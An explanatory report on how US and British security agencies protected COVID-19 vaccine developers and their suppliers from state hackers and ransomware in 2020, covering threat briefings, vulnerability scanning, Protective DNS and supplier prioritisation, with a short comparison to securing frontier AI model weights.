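# How governments defended COVID-19 vaccine developers from hackers in 2020, and what it shows for AI developers

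## What did governments set out to protect in 2020, and from whom?

In 2020 the United States, Britain and allies such as Canada used their intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to defend companies and universities that were developing COVID-19 vaccines. Unlike the state secrets that governments have long guarded, this research belonged to others and was stored on the networks of drug companies, small biotechnology firms and university laboratories, which decided how to secure it. Governments paid for much of the work, ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would succeed, and could not have made one without these organisations.

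Governments also needed a vaccine quickly. A new vaccine normally takes at least ten years, but British officials wanted one in 12 to 18 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). In June 2020 those officials estimated a 26% to 77% chance of developing a vaccine, delivering it on schedule and getting it to the public. According to an official estimate in the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), vaccination may have averted as many as 128,000 deaths and 262,000 hospital admissions by the end of September 2021.

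### Private research, public money

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense to speed the development, production and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They backed six vaccines, from Pfizer and BioNTech; Moderna; AstraZeneca; Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson; Sanofi and GSK; and Novavax.

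The US government paid Moderna and the Sanofi–GSK partnership to develop their vaccines but only bought doses from Novavax and the Pfizer–BioNTech partnership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). It needed the laboratories in both groups to stay secure. Security was one of Operation Warp Speed's five areas of work, and was handled by a Security and Assurance team drawn from several agencies. CyberScoop's *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research* gave the first public account of the team.

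Britain's equivalent was the Vaccine Taskforce, which the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, set up in April 2020. Its chair, Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister. In its year-end account, the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) said its objectives were to secure promising vaccines for the British population, help distribute vaccines abroad, and prepare the country for future pandemics. It brought people from industry into government to choose among candidate vaccines, because ministers doubted that the civil service knew enough to do so quickly.

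By 8 December 2020 Britain had signed contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The largest order, 100 million doses, was for the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca vaccine. Officials had agreed to pay £914 million up front, before the regulator had approved anything, and under two of the five contracts they could not recover the up-front payments if the vaccine failed. The National Audit Office described the business department as "reliant" on the drug companies, and the word fits both countries. A break-in at a private firm could waste public money and, more seriously, delay a vaccine.

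### Theft, tampering and delay

Theft was the harm officials could already see happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explained in a joint warning of May 2020, *APT groups target healthcare and essential services*, that states wanted the research for their own medical programmes. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and well-funded hacking group, usually working for a state.

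Russia and China were the main culprits. In July 2020 Britain, the US and Canada publicly blamed APT29, a group they attribute to Russian intelligence, for targeting vaccine developers. That month US prosecutors also charged two men with helping Chinese intelligence agencies target vaccine research, and CyberScoop reported that hackers linked to Chinese intelligence had targeted Moderna. Fortune's *COVID-19 vaccine distribution effort targeted by hackers* (2020) reports that Microsoft detected both Russian and North Korean attempts against drug companies and vaccine researchers. Security researchers cited by the NZ Herald said that by the autumn more than a dozen countries had used military and intelligence hackers against each other's pandemic responses.

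American officials disagreed about how much theft mattered, but they were talking about different files. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told a House subcommittee in July 2020 that hackers who stole trial results would only get them a few days before the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed them. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told CyberScoop that he would share the results and the vaccine itself with the world, but not how a company had developed it. Fauci's point holds for trial results, which scientists mean to publish anyway, but not for the know-how behind the vaccine.

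William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, argued that whichever nation got the research would have financial and geopolitical leverage for a decade. The FBI and CISA warned in *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations* (May 2020) that theft also "jeopardizes the delivery of secure, effective, and efficient treatment options". They did not explain how copying a file would delay treatment. The most likely cause of delay is that a company that discovers an intruder may have to take systems offline while it investigates.

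Fauci's argument also does not apply to tampering. An intruder who can copy a trial database may be able to change it, and in a vaccine trial small changes could do a lot of damage. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the doctors know who received the vaccine and who received a placebo. Researchers learn whether the vaccine works by comparing infections in the two groups after the assignments are revealed. If someone had altered the records of who received the vaccine or who fell ill, the comparison would give a wrong answer.

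Brett Goldstein, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told CyberScoop that his team worried about data being tampered with at the company, in transit to the government and inside the government's own systems. Defense officials feared that an incident could mean scrapping months of research, or lead the government to produce a hazardous vaccine. They also feared that the perception of interference would put people off the finished vaccine, even if no hacker had changed any data. Beau Woods, a security researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, thought the health industry was ill-prepared for tampering because it had come to think of security mainly as keeping patients' records private.

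The third fear was disruption. Bryan Ware, who ran cybersecurity at CISA, told CyberScoop that the activity his agency could see was espionage, but that attacks to delay production might come much later. Any delay would harm both public health and the economy. In a September 2020 speech, Josh Corman, a security specialist who had joined CISA for the pandemic, said that holding up distribution by one month could mean five million more people falling sick (reported by Curran in the trade publication MeriTalk). He was appealing for help, and his figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The UK Vaccine Taskforce put the pandemic's cost to the British economy at £20.8 billion a month.

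An attacker could cause such a delay without reaching Pfizer or Moderna. Corman was particularly worried about a tiny company that had no cybersecurity staff and was one of the few in the world making an ingredient the mRNA vaccines needed. "You could sneeze on that one company, and they would be disrupted," he said, as quoted by his volunteer security group, I Am The Cavalry, in *The COVID-19 vaccines weren't hacked this task force is one reason why* (2021). The NCSC and CISA had warned more generally in May that attackers treat suppliers as a weak link to better-protected targets.

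Criminals were a threat too. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its data until it pays. On 20 September 2020, ransomware hit eResearchTechnology, a Philadelphia company that makes software for clinical trials. The company said researchers had used its software in three-quarters of the trials that led to US drug approvals in 2019. It took its systems offline, and some customers had to track trial patients with pen and paper, the NZ Herald reported. One customer, IQVIA, was helping to manage AstraZeneca's vaccine trial. IQVIA had backups and said the effect was limited. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson reported no effect on their vaccine trials.

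The following month CISA, the FBI and the health department issued *Ransomware Activity Targeting the Healthcare and Public Health Sector*, a warning about gangs attacking health organisations for money. These gangs did not much care what their victims made, so an attack could stall vaccine work even if no one had targeted it.

### What the agencies could do that a company could not

State agencies had information and legal powers that no company has, which is a better argument for involving them than Alexander's claim that a nation-state wins every time it attacks a company. His claim is too strong, since Microsoft described the Russian and North Korean attempts it had detected as mostly unsuccessful, though it did not reveal how many had succeeded or how serious the successful ones were.

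The NSA gathers signals intelligence by intercepting the communications and data of foreign targets. It may therefore see hackers preparing an attack or attacking someone else, whereas a company sees them only when they reach its own network. In 2020 the NSA detected Russian intelligence hackers going after American vaccine research. Its Cybersecurity Directorate, then less than a year old, handled the agency's part in protecting vaccine developers. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former general counsel, told CyberScoop that the agency had never had a lead for health.

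Knowledge of that kind is useful to a company mostly in the form of indicators of compromise, which are pieces of data that suggest an attack, such as a malicious web address or the digital signature of a harmful file. The company's security staff load them into their monitoring tools, and any match shows where to start investigating. Attackers can change addresses and rewrite files, so a company that finds no match may still have been attacked. Agencies also have to work out which indicators they can release without exposing a secret source. An automated system cut the time this took British officials from several hours to seconds, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020).

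CISA is the civilian agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure. During Operation Warp Speed it offered companies vulnerability scanning, shared information and help after an attack, as its acting director Brandon Wales told senators, according to Defense Daily. Vulnerability scanning means checking an organisation's internet-facing computers from outside for publicly known flaws that could let an intruder in, so that the owner can install the fix. Defenders try to find these flaws before attackers, who run the same kind of check. The NCSC and CISA had seen state hackers scanning targeted companies' websites for out-of-date software. A large drug company can buy scanning, but it cannot buy CISA's position among many companies, which let the agency take technical details from an incident at one and pass them to the others.

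The FBI investigates computer intrusions, which are crimes whether the motive is profit or espionage. It can therefore use legal process, such as a warrant for the records of a server the hackers rented, and those records may lead it to other victims who do not yet know they were hacked. The Congressional Research Service's *Justice Department's Role in Cyber Incident Response* explains that the FBI also leads on attribution, which means tying hacking activity to particular people or organisations. Attribution is a judgement made with some degree of confidence. The NCSC, for instance, assessed that APT29 "almost certainly" operated as part of Russian intelligence. A company may have a good guess about who broke in, but it cannot bring charges or speak for a government.

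The Defense Digital Service was a team of 82 engineers, data scientists and computer scientists at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *'SWAT team of nerds' tackles tough tech challenges*. It worked with the NSA to secure Operation Warp Speed's critical data and systems, WorkScoop reported. Drug companies can hire such engineers but cannot send them into government networks, where Goldstein feared that someone might alter trial data after a company had handed it over. Nearly all of the service's staff resigned in 2025, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*.

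In Britain, the NCSC did much of what the Americans split between the NSA and CISA. It was set up in 2016 as the public-facing part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on secret intelligence and also advise a university's IT department. It handled 723 incidents in the year to August 2020, around 200 of them related to the coronavirus, and it supported the Vaccine Taskforce, universities and drug companies.

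### The parallel with AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their most valuable secret, a model's weights, is unusually compact. The weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. In 2026 US agencies said that foreign actors were targeting these companies. As with the vaccines, the research is in private hands and governments have come to regard it as nationally important, so the question is again what a state can do to defend research it does not own.

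## How did the United States protect the companies in Operation Warp Speed?

The United States protected vaccine companies mainly by sharing intelligence with them, checking their defences for free and helping them investigate break-ins. The companies kept control of their own networks and could turn the help down. At first the government concentrated on about 30 large companies. From July 2020, CISA identified hundreds of smaller suppliers that the vaccines depended on, some of which had nobody working on security.

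### The Security and Assurance team

Army Brigadier General Michael McCurry led Operation Warp Speed's Security and Assurance team, whose members came from the Defense Digital Service, the NSA, the FBI, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. CyberScoop reported that the Defense Digital Service and the NSA began some of the work soon after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, two months before the government announced Operation Warp Speed. George Barnes, the NSA's deputy director, said that phone calls asking for the agency's help with medical research began a few days into March, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSA's cyber wing aims to guard COVID-19 research, expand outreach* (2020).

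The Pentagon agencies on the team met daily to follow events as they happened. One reason to meet so often is that each agency sees only part of an attack. For example, the NSA might know that hackers were interested in a company, the FBI might be investigating the same hackers, and CISA might know that the company was running out-of-date software. Together, these facts are much more alarming than any one of them alone.

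The team also handled physical security. *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort* (2020), a Defense Department news story by Lisa Simunaci, reports that team members worked with manufacturers to keep deliveries of raw materials safe, screened participants before each shipment and tracked the vaccine in transit. The U.S. Marshals Service, which already guarded the government's stockpile of emergency medical supplies, helped protect the first shipments in December 2020. McCurry also joined a call with more than 1,500 state and local police agencies to discuss what they could do.

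McCurry described the team's approach to companies as "inform, harden, monitor and prepare to respond when necessary". Most of its cybersecurity work fits under one of those four headings.

### Inform

Bryan Ware of CISA told CyberScoop that the team gave companies both classified and unclassified threat briefings. A classified briefing can explain which foreign intelligence service is interested in a company and how the government knows. But only people with security clearances can attend, and they cannot enter what they heard into the company's monitoring tools. An unclassified briefing leaves out the sources and much of the context, but the company's staff can act on it right away.

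The NSA's main contribution was intelligence for warnings like these. Barnes said signals intelligence could show medical researchers what information foreign governments were after, and the tools and methods they were using to get it. A company that learns hackers are after its manufacturing process, and not its trial results, knows which servers to guard first. Barnes also said he wanted the NSA to do what no one else could and to avoid duplicating other agencies' work. CISA handled routine services such as scanning.

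Companies had not always found the NSA's information useful. The Federal Laboratory Consortium reported that Curtis Dukes, who once ran an earlier defensive branch of the agency, said in 2019 that declassification watered down most threat data. In December 2020, Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that the partnership with the NSA was better than at any time in his 15 years at the Department of Homeland Security, and that declassification was happening quickly (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *State and Local Cybersecurity*, 2021). Wales was assessing his own agency's partnership, however, and he did not say how long declassification took.

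Ware said the team had told companies about "a number" of cases in which intelligence or law enforcement agencies had seen hackers targeting them. The best-known example is Moderna, which the FBI warned. The July 2020 indictment of two Chinese nationals described "reconnaissance" that January against a Massachusetts biotech firm known to be working on a coronavirus vaccine, according to Ynetnews' *Chinese-backed hackers targeted COVID-19 vaccine firm Moderna*. Prosecutors did not name the firm. Moderna, which is based in Massachusetts and had announced its vaccine candidate in January, then confirmed that it had been in contact with the FBI and knew of the suspected activity.

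Security experts quoted in a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2020) said "reconnaissance" can mean either probing a public website for weaknesses or looking for important accounts after getting into a network. Hackers probe every large company's website all the time, whereas looking through accounts means they are already inside. Moderna's spokesman, Ray Jordan, declined to give details, so it is unclear which kind the FBI had warned the company about. The date of the warning is also unclear. A warning in January would have given Moderna a chance to stop the hackers, while one in July would mostly have helped it search old records for signs of them.

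The FBI wanted companies to know its agents before they needed help. It told a cybersecurity conference in 2021 that agents in every field office now spent a great deal of time getting to know local companies and universities (Boston College, 2021). The agents also passed on threat intelligence, some of it from sensitive sources. *Moderna and FBI Boston partner over cybersecurity threats*, an article in the student newspaper The Mass Media, reports that the bureau's Boston office later publicised a partnership with Moderna alongside a campaign to make New England organisations more aware of cyber threats.

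Some warnings drew on private research rather than government secrets. In late 2020 IBM's security researchers found that hackers were impersonating a biomedical company in emails to firms in the "cold chain", which stores and transports vaccines at low temperatures. The emails looked like requests for price quotations for a vaccine programme but were meant to collect passwords. In an alert on 3 December, *IBM Releases Report on Cyber Actors Targeting the COVID-19 Vaccine Supply Chain* (2020), CISA urged Operation Warp Speed organisations to read IBM's findings.

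### Harden

Hardening means closing the ways into a network before attackers use them. The team's main tool for this was Cyber Hygiene, a free CISA service that regularly scans each organisation for vulnerabilities and automatically sends it the results.

Boyden Rohner, who worked on vulnerabilities at CISA, said that the country had gone into the pandemic with "inconsistent cyber hygiene practices", Information Age (2020) reported. Wales told senators that attacks on virtual private networks, the software employees use to connect to an office network from home, had grown dramatically over the year. Many more employees were connecting this way in 2020. The software's makers had already issued fixes for most of the flaws, but some customers had not installed them. Attackers can also read the public announcement of a fix, so a company that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before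 the announcement.

A company with a clean Cyber Hygiene report could still be hacked through a phishing email. An outside scan can find an unpatched virtual private network, but it cannot stop an employee from clicking on a link. Wales guessed that at least half of intrusions still involved phishing emails.

CISA also did detailed assessments, including reviews of network architecture, which is how a company's systems are arranged and connected. Wales advised organisations in general to put extra barriers around their most sensitive systems, so that an intruder could not easily turn a small compromise into a much more serious one. At a vaccine manufacturer, for instance, a hacker who had stolen a receptionist's password should not be able to reach the machines that fill the vials. An automatic scan from outside will not reveal whether a hacker could do this, so someone with expertise has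 to spend time studying the network.

Cerner, a health records company whose software helped organisations schedule vaccinations and track doses, was one of the few to talk publicly about CISA's review of its security. CISA found that the company's protections were already strong. Kevin Hutchison, who managed Cerner's cybersecurity operations, called this "a good pat on the back", according to The Verge's *The COVID-19 vaccines weren't hacked*, published in July 2021. His comment is good evidence that the service was welcome, but companies with strong security, like Cerner, probably needed it least.

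### Monitor

CISA ran a second service, Overwatch, with the intelligence agencies. Analysts looked for threats involving a company's name, web domains or IP addresses in intelligence the government had already collected, so they did not need to install anything at the company or watch its traffic.

Suppose an intelligence agency had obtained a hacking group's list of targets. The analyst who first read it might not recognize one IP address among thousands. If Overwatch had a record that the address belonged to a vaccine maker, someone could warn the company. However, the method could only find threats that the government's spies had already come across.

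Network monitoring goes much further. CISA installs a sensor that inspects a company's network traffic for signs of an attack, such as a connection to a server that hackers are known to use. In December 2020, Wales promised that CISA would monitor the networks of up to 15 companies.

CISA's *Year in Review 2021* (2021) reports that the agency completed its first sensor deployment for a COVID-19 "fill and finish" manufacturer only as vaccines were becoming more widely available. Such manufacturers put vaccine into vials and package it. CISA described this company as the first of several but gave no total. The sensors may have helped to protect production, but they came too late to protect the original research.

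### Prepare to respond

CISA assigned specific staff members to some of the most prominent companies to deal with incidents and other security problems. In an emergency, a company may have only hours to decide whether to disconnect a laboratory from the internet, so it is important to know whom to call. Beau Woods, an adviser to CISA, told The Verge that much of the work was building trust, "so that when they pick up the phone, they know who you are". Some companies went back to CISA for a second opinion after spotting suspicious activity that they thought they had caught in time.

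CISA used these contacts in December 2020, when it learned that hackers had tampered with Orion, a widely used network management program made by the company SolarWinds. The agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected versions or switch them off. Within 72 hours, every agency that had reported using one had disconnected it, according to CISA's *2020 Year in Review* (2020). CISA could not give vaccine companies the same order, so it published technical advice and its staff contacted companies they already knew. Steve Luczynski, who led CISA's COVID task force, said the staff already had the right names and email addresses.

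If a company found an intruder, CISA could help it work out how the hackers got in, what they reached and whether they were still there. After each incident, the Department of Homeland Security shared technical indicators with the other Warp Speed companies, Ware told CyberScoop. Hackers who targeted one vaccine developer were likely to try others, often with the same servers and files, so an investigation at one company could protect the rest.

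The Pentagon protected the government side of Operation Warp Speed. In some cases, it offered to review suspicious attacks aimed at officials working on the program. Those officials were an obvious alternative target for hackers who could not break into the companies.

### An illustrative case: one hostile server

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. In August 2020, the NSA is watching a group of foreign hackers and sees them rent a server. The hackers use it to probe a list of internet addresses, one of which belongs to a company that makes a vaccine ingredient. The NSA's report is secret because it could show the hackers how the agency was watching them.

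An Overwatch search connects the address to the company. The NSA then prepares a version of its report that CISA can pass on. This version includes the server's address and the dates the hackers used it, but leaves out who they are and how the agency found them. Without knowing which group it is dealing with, the company can't prepare as well.

A CISA employee phones the company's head of IT, who searches its network records for the server's address. If the address doesn't appear, the company blocks it, and the work has taken an hour. If the server has tried to connect and failed, the company checks what the hackers were trying to reach. The worst result is finding that one of the company's own computers has contacted the server, because an intruder may already be controlling that computer or copying data from it.

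Suppose the company finds such a record and asks CISA for help. Investigators trace the break-in to an email that an employee opened nine days earlier. They also find a malicious file and the address of a second server that the NSA had not known about. CISA sends both to the other Warp Speed companies without naming the victim. One of those companies finds the same email unopened in a scientist's inbox and deletes it. Meanwhile, the FBI gets a warrant for the second server's records and discovers two more victims.

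This could fail if the hackers moved to a new server before the NSA had cleared the old address for release. It could also fail if the company had deleted the records it needed, or if it had no one who knew how to search them, which was a real possibility at some of the smaller vaccine suppliers.

### What CISA had done by December 2020

Wales gave the fullest set of figures in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2020. They cover the services companies had taken up and the work CISA had done since Operation Warp Speed began in May. "Primes" are the companies directly responsible for delivering vaccines, not their suppliers.

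| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Hygiene, most important organisations | 62%, up from 5% at the start of the pandemic | Organisations that had signed up for scans |
| Cyber Hygiene, primes | 100% | Primes that had signed up for scans |
| Overwatch, most important organisations | 62%, up from 0% | Organisations whose names and addresses the service covered |
| Overwatch, primes | 100% | Primes whose names and addresses the service covered |
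| Advance warnings | 4 | Warnings of state-sponsored cyber threats |
| Critical-vulnerability notices | 8 | Serious flaws that CISA reported |
| Other notifications | 6 | Messages to organisations about a serious flaw, targeting or a compromise |
| Public alerts | 2 | Published advisories about threats to Warp Speed organisations |
| Incident investigations | 6 | Incidents that CISA looked into |
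| Detailed assessments | 17 | Reviews that went deeper than an automatic scan |
| Network monitoring | Up to 15 companies | A promise of future work |

The percentages, most of which Defense Daily reported at the time, show a large increase in a few months. They are hard to convert into numbers of companies because Wales did not say how many organisations counted as "most important". If he meant the 30 or so large companies on the official list, 62% would be about 19 and 5% would be one or two.

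However the figure is interpreted, more than a third of the most important organisations had not signed up for a free scan by the month the first vaccines shipped. Some may have had good scanning of their own. The figure counts enrolments, so it does not show how quickly the companies that signed up fixed the flaws CISA found.

The six investigations may not all have confirmed a break-in. The "other notifications" include some about critical vulnerabilities, so adding them to the eight notices might count the same flaw twice. The count of eight could mean that the companies were well defended, or that CISA's scans could cover only a small part of their networks.

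The four advance warnings are the most interesting figure in the table because a company cannot buy the NSA's intelligence on foreign hackers. Four is not many for about seven months' work, but one timely warning to the right company could justify the whole service. Wales did not say what happened after any of the warnings, and their number does not show whether the protection prevented delays.

Cyber Hygiene, by contrast, was cheap to extend because CISA was already running it. CISA says it took on 802 new scanning customers across all sectors in 2020, and the vaccine companies can have been only a small part of that total.

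The companies have said very little about this. CyberScoop approached more than a dozen besides Moderna, and many declined to comment or did not reply. Others said only that cybersecurity was a "priority". Public information about the programme therefore comes mostly from the officials who ran it.

### Choosing whom to protect

CISA first gave priority to the companies in Operation Warp Speed, which Woods described as roughly the 30 biggest companies involved in vaccines, from research to shipping. But each of those companies had its own suppliers, many of which were not on the priority list.

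Josh Corman joined CISA in July 2020, one of dozens of people it hired for the pandemic using emergency powers under the CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in March. The agency already had an emergency effort to help hospitals, called Project Taken. Corman helped design a COVID task force that also worked on vaccines. He told The Verge that no one had an answer when he asked which smaller, less obvious companies could stop a vaccine altogether if someone disrupted them.

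Corman and two colleagues, Michelle Holko and the physician Reuven Pasternak, devised a way to rank suppliers by whether their product was in short supply, whether another product could easily replace it, and how heavily the vaccine makers depended on it. A large firm that makes cardboard boxes would rank low, since a customer could buy boxes elsewhere. The only maker of a chemical that two vaccines needed would rank near the top, even if it had just 40 employees. The team also asked other countries for the names of companies that mattered to vaccine development.

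The ranking identified hundreds of companies, some of which had fewer than 100 staff and had never thought much about cybersecurity. Corman said that a few that nobody had nominated "bubbled up right to the top". In *Statement of Joshua Corman* (2022), his testimony to the Senate health committee, he called the ranking the "Ball Bearings" analysis. The name refers to the kind of small part that a large machine can't run without. He described these companies as "Target Rich, but Cyber Poor" and said that most lacked even basic security.

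Luczynski's team then had to persuade these firms to accept help. "Everybody's concerned when the government's calling," he said. Many had never heard of CISA, which was less than two years old when Corman arrived. Staff explained that they were not regulators and were offering a service. In The Parallax's *Josh Corman on joining CISA to secure vaccines*, an interview from early 2021, Corman compared the agency to a fire department. According to Woods, many companies were eager to accept once they understood the offer.

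One of them was apparently the tiny mRNA supplier that had worried Corman. It immediately accepted CISA's services, including an early-warning system, and officials later moved it into a higher-risk tier that gave it access to more help.

Free services could do only so much for a small company. A scan produces a list of flaws, but someone has to understand the list and install the fixes. A large drug company's security team can act on a good warning straight away, while a 50-person chemical firm may first need to hire someone. Corman told The Parallax that CISA might need new legal powers to buy better security systems for small companies, and a plan for improving their security in stages.

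As the vaccines progressed, the list's focus shifted from research and development to manufacturing and distribution. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had to stay cold, so the task force learned about refrigerated storage. In November 2020, ransomware hit cold-storage facilities in the United States. CISA's planners met every two weeks, and their work could shift from cold storage to false rumours about vaccines between one meeting and the next.

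Corman's approach also showed that some small and medium-sized companies fell below the federal COVID response's thresholds for receiving services, even though CISA's analysis found them critical to making vaccines in quantity. According to CISA, it doubled the monitoring services it provided to such companies in 2021, though it did not publish the starting number. It also began a pilot programme to scan the public internet connections of more than 700 organisations in the vaccine supply chain, more than 20 times as many as were on the original list, and tell them about the risks it found.

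These arrangements were temporary. The government renamed Operation Warp Speed the Countermeasures Acceleration Group, and the agreement between the health and defence departments that supported it expired on 31 December 2021, HHS told senators. CISA's COVID task force ended the following month.

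## How did Britain protect the Oxford and AstraZeneca vaccine?

Britain relied mainly on one agency, the NCSC. It advised vaccine developers on threats and let some of them use free defences it had built for public bodies. At the University of Oxford, NCSC staff worked alongside the university's security team, and a ransomware attack in autumn 2020 failed. The NCSC later said the attack could have caused significant disruption, but neither it nor Oxford has published much about what happened.

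### One agency instead of several

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so one British organisation could collect secret intelligence, decide how much of it to release and phone the university with a warning. In the United States, a warning based on secret intelligence usually had to pass from the NSA to CISA before it reached a company. GCHQ's director, Jeremy Fleming, said in 2020 that other countries were trying much harder to steal or disrupt the work of British laboratories, and that his 10,000 staff had "stepped in" to help (Harding, *Britain's top spy agency sees workload spike amid Covid-19 vaccine hunt*). That figure is GCHQ's whole workforce, and only a small part of it can have worked on vaccines.

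The NCSC's handling of indicators of compromise shows the advantage of a single agency most clearly. Some indicators came from its own declassified material. Others came from staff on loan from private threat-intelligence firms, who also helped the agency's analysts check each indicator before release. From March to August 2020 the NCSC sent more than 200,000 indicators to its own blocking service, Protective DNS, and to partners in Britain and abroad. Once an address was added to Protective DNS, it was blocked for every organisation that used the service. An American company that received the same address from CISA still had to load it into its monitoring tools.

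The NCSC also worked with the Vaccine Taskforce. The Taskforce knew which companies Britain had contracts with, but not necessarily which smaller firms supplied those companies. By July 2020 the NCSC was working with the vaccine projects at Oxford and Imperial College London, according to City AM's *Kremlin-backed Cozy Bear hackers target UK coronavirus vaccine secrets*.

Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said in October 2020 that MI5 was also watching for attempts to steal vaccine research or "fiddle with the data". The National reported that he was also worried that someone might spread doubts about sound research. Jisc, a non-profit that runs the computer network connecting British universities, helped the NCSC reach the universities' IT departments.

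A drawback of having a single agency is that the free help comes from an intelligence service. Protective DNS, for instance, keeps a record of the websites that an organisation's computers look up. A drug company with foreign owners may be less willing to accept this than a government department.

### Advice and basic checks

The NCSC gave threat assessments and guidance to more than 80 companies and 14 universities. A threat assessment describes who is likely to attack an organisation, what they want and how they usually get in, and guidance covers what to do about it. Both take few resources to provide, which helps to explain how the NCSC reached more organisations than the 30 or so companies on the original American list. The NCSC's count does not show how many recipients acted on the advice.

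In September 2019, before the pandemic, the NCSC and the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure began a campaign to warn academics that hostile states were interested in their research.

The NCSC also ran a set of free, largely automated services called Active Cyber Defence. Before 2020 it offered them mostly to public bodies, but during the pandemic it opened several to universities and, in some cases, to private companies that would not normally have qualified. The NCSC's review of the services in 2020, *Active Cyber Defence*, gives figures for most of them.

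Web Check regularly examines an organisation's websites for common security problems, such as out-of-date software, and tells the owner how to fix them. By the end of 2020, 91 universities and further education colleges had signed up. The problems it looks for include remote desktop connections (which let someone control a computer from elsewhere) left open to the whole internet. It found 2,392 of these in 2020, up from 1,002 in 2019, partly because it checked more sites. The NCSC described Web Check as an "entry level" set of checks and said organisations with key roles in the pandemic tended to get more tailored help.

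Mail Check deals with forged email. Anyone can send a message that appears to come from a university's address, and a scientist is more likely to open an attachment that seems to come from a colleague. Using a standard called DMARC, the university can publish an instruction for how other organisations' mail systems should handle messages that use its address but fail an authenticity check. The strictest instruction is to reject them, and a milder one is to quarantine them, usually in the junk folder. Mail Check shows the university which of its own messages would pass the check and helps it set the instruction correctly.

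Over two weeks, 36,642 malicious emails appeared to come from the domain of one university, which the NCSC did not name. They made up 30% of all email apparently sent from that domain. The university then told mail systems to quarantine forgeries, and in the next two weeks the NCSC found only five such messages.

Most universities did not get that far in 2020. Between April and December, 116 universities joined Mail Check. By the end of that period, only 25 of 164 had told mail systems to quarantine or reject emails that forged their main domain, up from 17 at the start. A typical university had 10 to 15 systems that sent email, for example to alumni or applicants. Its IT staff had to find and configure all of them first, or the new instruction would have blocked the university's own messages. Further education colleges had simpler systems and moved faster.

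A third service, Early Warning, resembles the American Overwatch. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC alerts it if they appear in reports of malicious activity. An alert often means something has already gone wrong, but it may arrive before the attacker has done much harm.

### How Protective DNS blocks a connection

Protective DNS, which the NCSC launched in 2017, can stop an attack without anyone at the organisation having to read a warning. It relies on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as ncsc.gov.uk into the numerical IP addresses that computers use to find each other. Before a computer can open a website, it normally has to get the site's IP address from a server called a resolver.

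Suppose that a vaccine supplier joins the service, and that one of its chemists later clicks on a link in a phishing email. The process, based on the NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)*, would go like this:

1. The supplier registers the internet addresses of its network. The NCSC adds them to a list of approved users, and the supplier's IT staff set their own resolver to send its questions to Protective DNS.
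2. The chemist clicks on the link, and the computer asks for the IP address of the website.
3. The supplier's resolver passes the question to Protective DNS.
4. Protective DNS compares the name with a database of rules about malicious domains. The NCSC compiles the rules from commercial, public and internal sources.
5. If the name is not in the database, Protective DNS returns the correct IP address and the website opens normally.
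6. If the name is there, Protective DNS withholds the address. The chemist sees a page explaining that the site may be malicious, and the computer never contacts the attacker's server.
7. The service logs the blocked request, so the IT staff can look for the computer that made it.

The same method works against malicious software that is already inside a network. Such software often has to contact its makers for instructions or additional programs, and it usually looks up a domain name to do so. If Protective DNS blocks the lookup, the software may be unable to do anything more, and defenders can see from the log that it is there.

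An attacker can get round the service by registering a domain that nobody has reported yet, or by using a numerical address, which needs no lookup. Requests to the service dropped when the first lockdown began in March 2020, and the NCSC realised that many people working from home were no longer using their employer's resolver. It developed an app that sends a laptop's requests to Protective DNS wherever the laptop is.

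In 2020 the service handled more than 237 billion requests and blocked nearly 105 million, about one in 2,300. Roughly 10 million of these were for domains linked to ransomware. One infected computer can request the same address thousands of times, so the figures don't show the number of attacks. Most of the users were public bodies.

The NCSC offered Protective DNS to the vaccine supply chain and to the Lighthouse Labs, the large laboratories that processed COVID-19 tests. Private organisations had not been able to use the service before. The NCSC did not say how many vaccine companies accepted, but it could expand the service quickly. In October 2020, after CISA warned that criminals were targeting American hospitals, the NCSC extended Protective DNS within 24 hours to a health and social care network that connected more than 1,000 organisations.

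The service's records were also useful after the SolarWinds hack was discovered in December 2020. The malicious version of SolarWinds' Orion software used DNS to communicate, so NCSC analysts could search old DNS requests to see which British public bodies it had affected and how badly. They could then help the worst-affected organisations first and reassure the others.

By May 2024, the NCSC no longer offered Protective DNS to the private sector, apart from a pilot for social housing providers. It had just chosen the American company Cloudflare to take over the service from Nominet, the British firm which had been running it. The service protected more than 1,400 organisations by then, according to *NCSC awards PDNS delivery to Cloudflare* (Horton, 2024).

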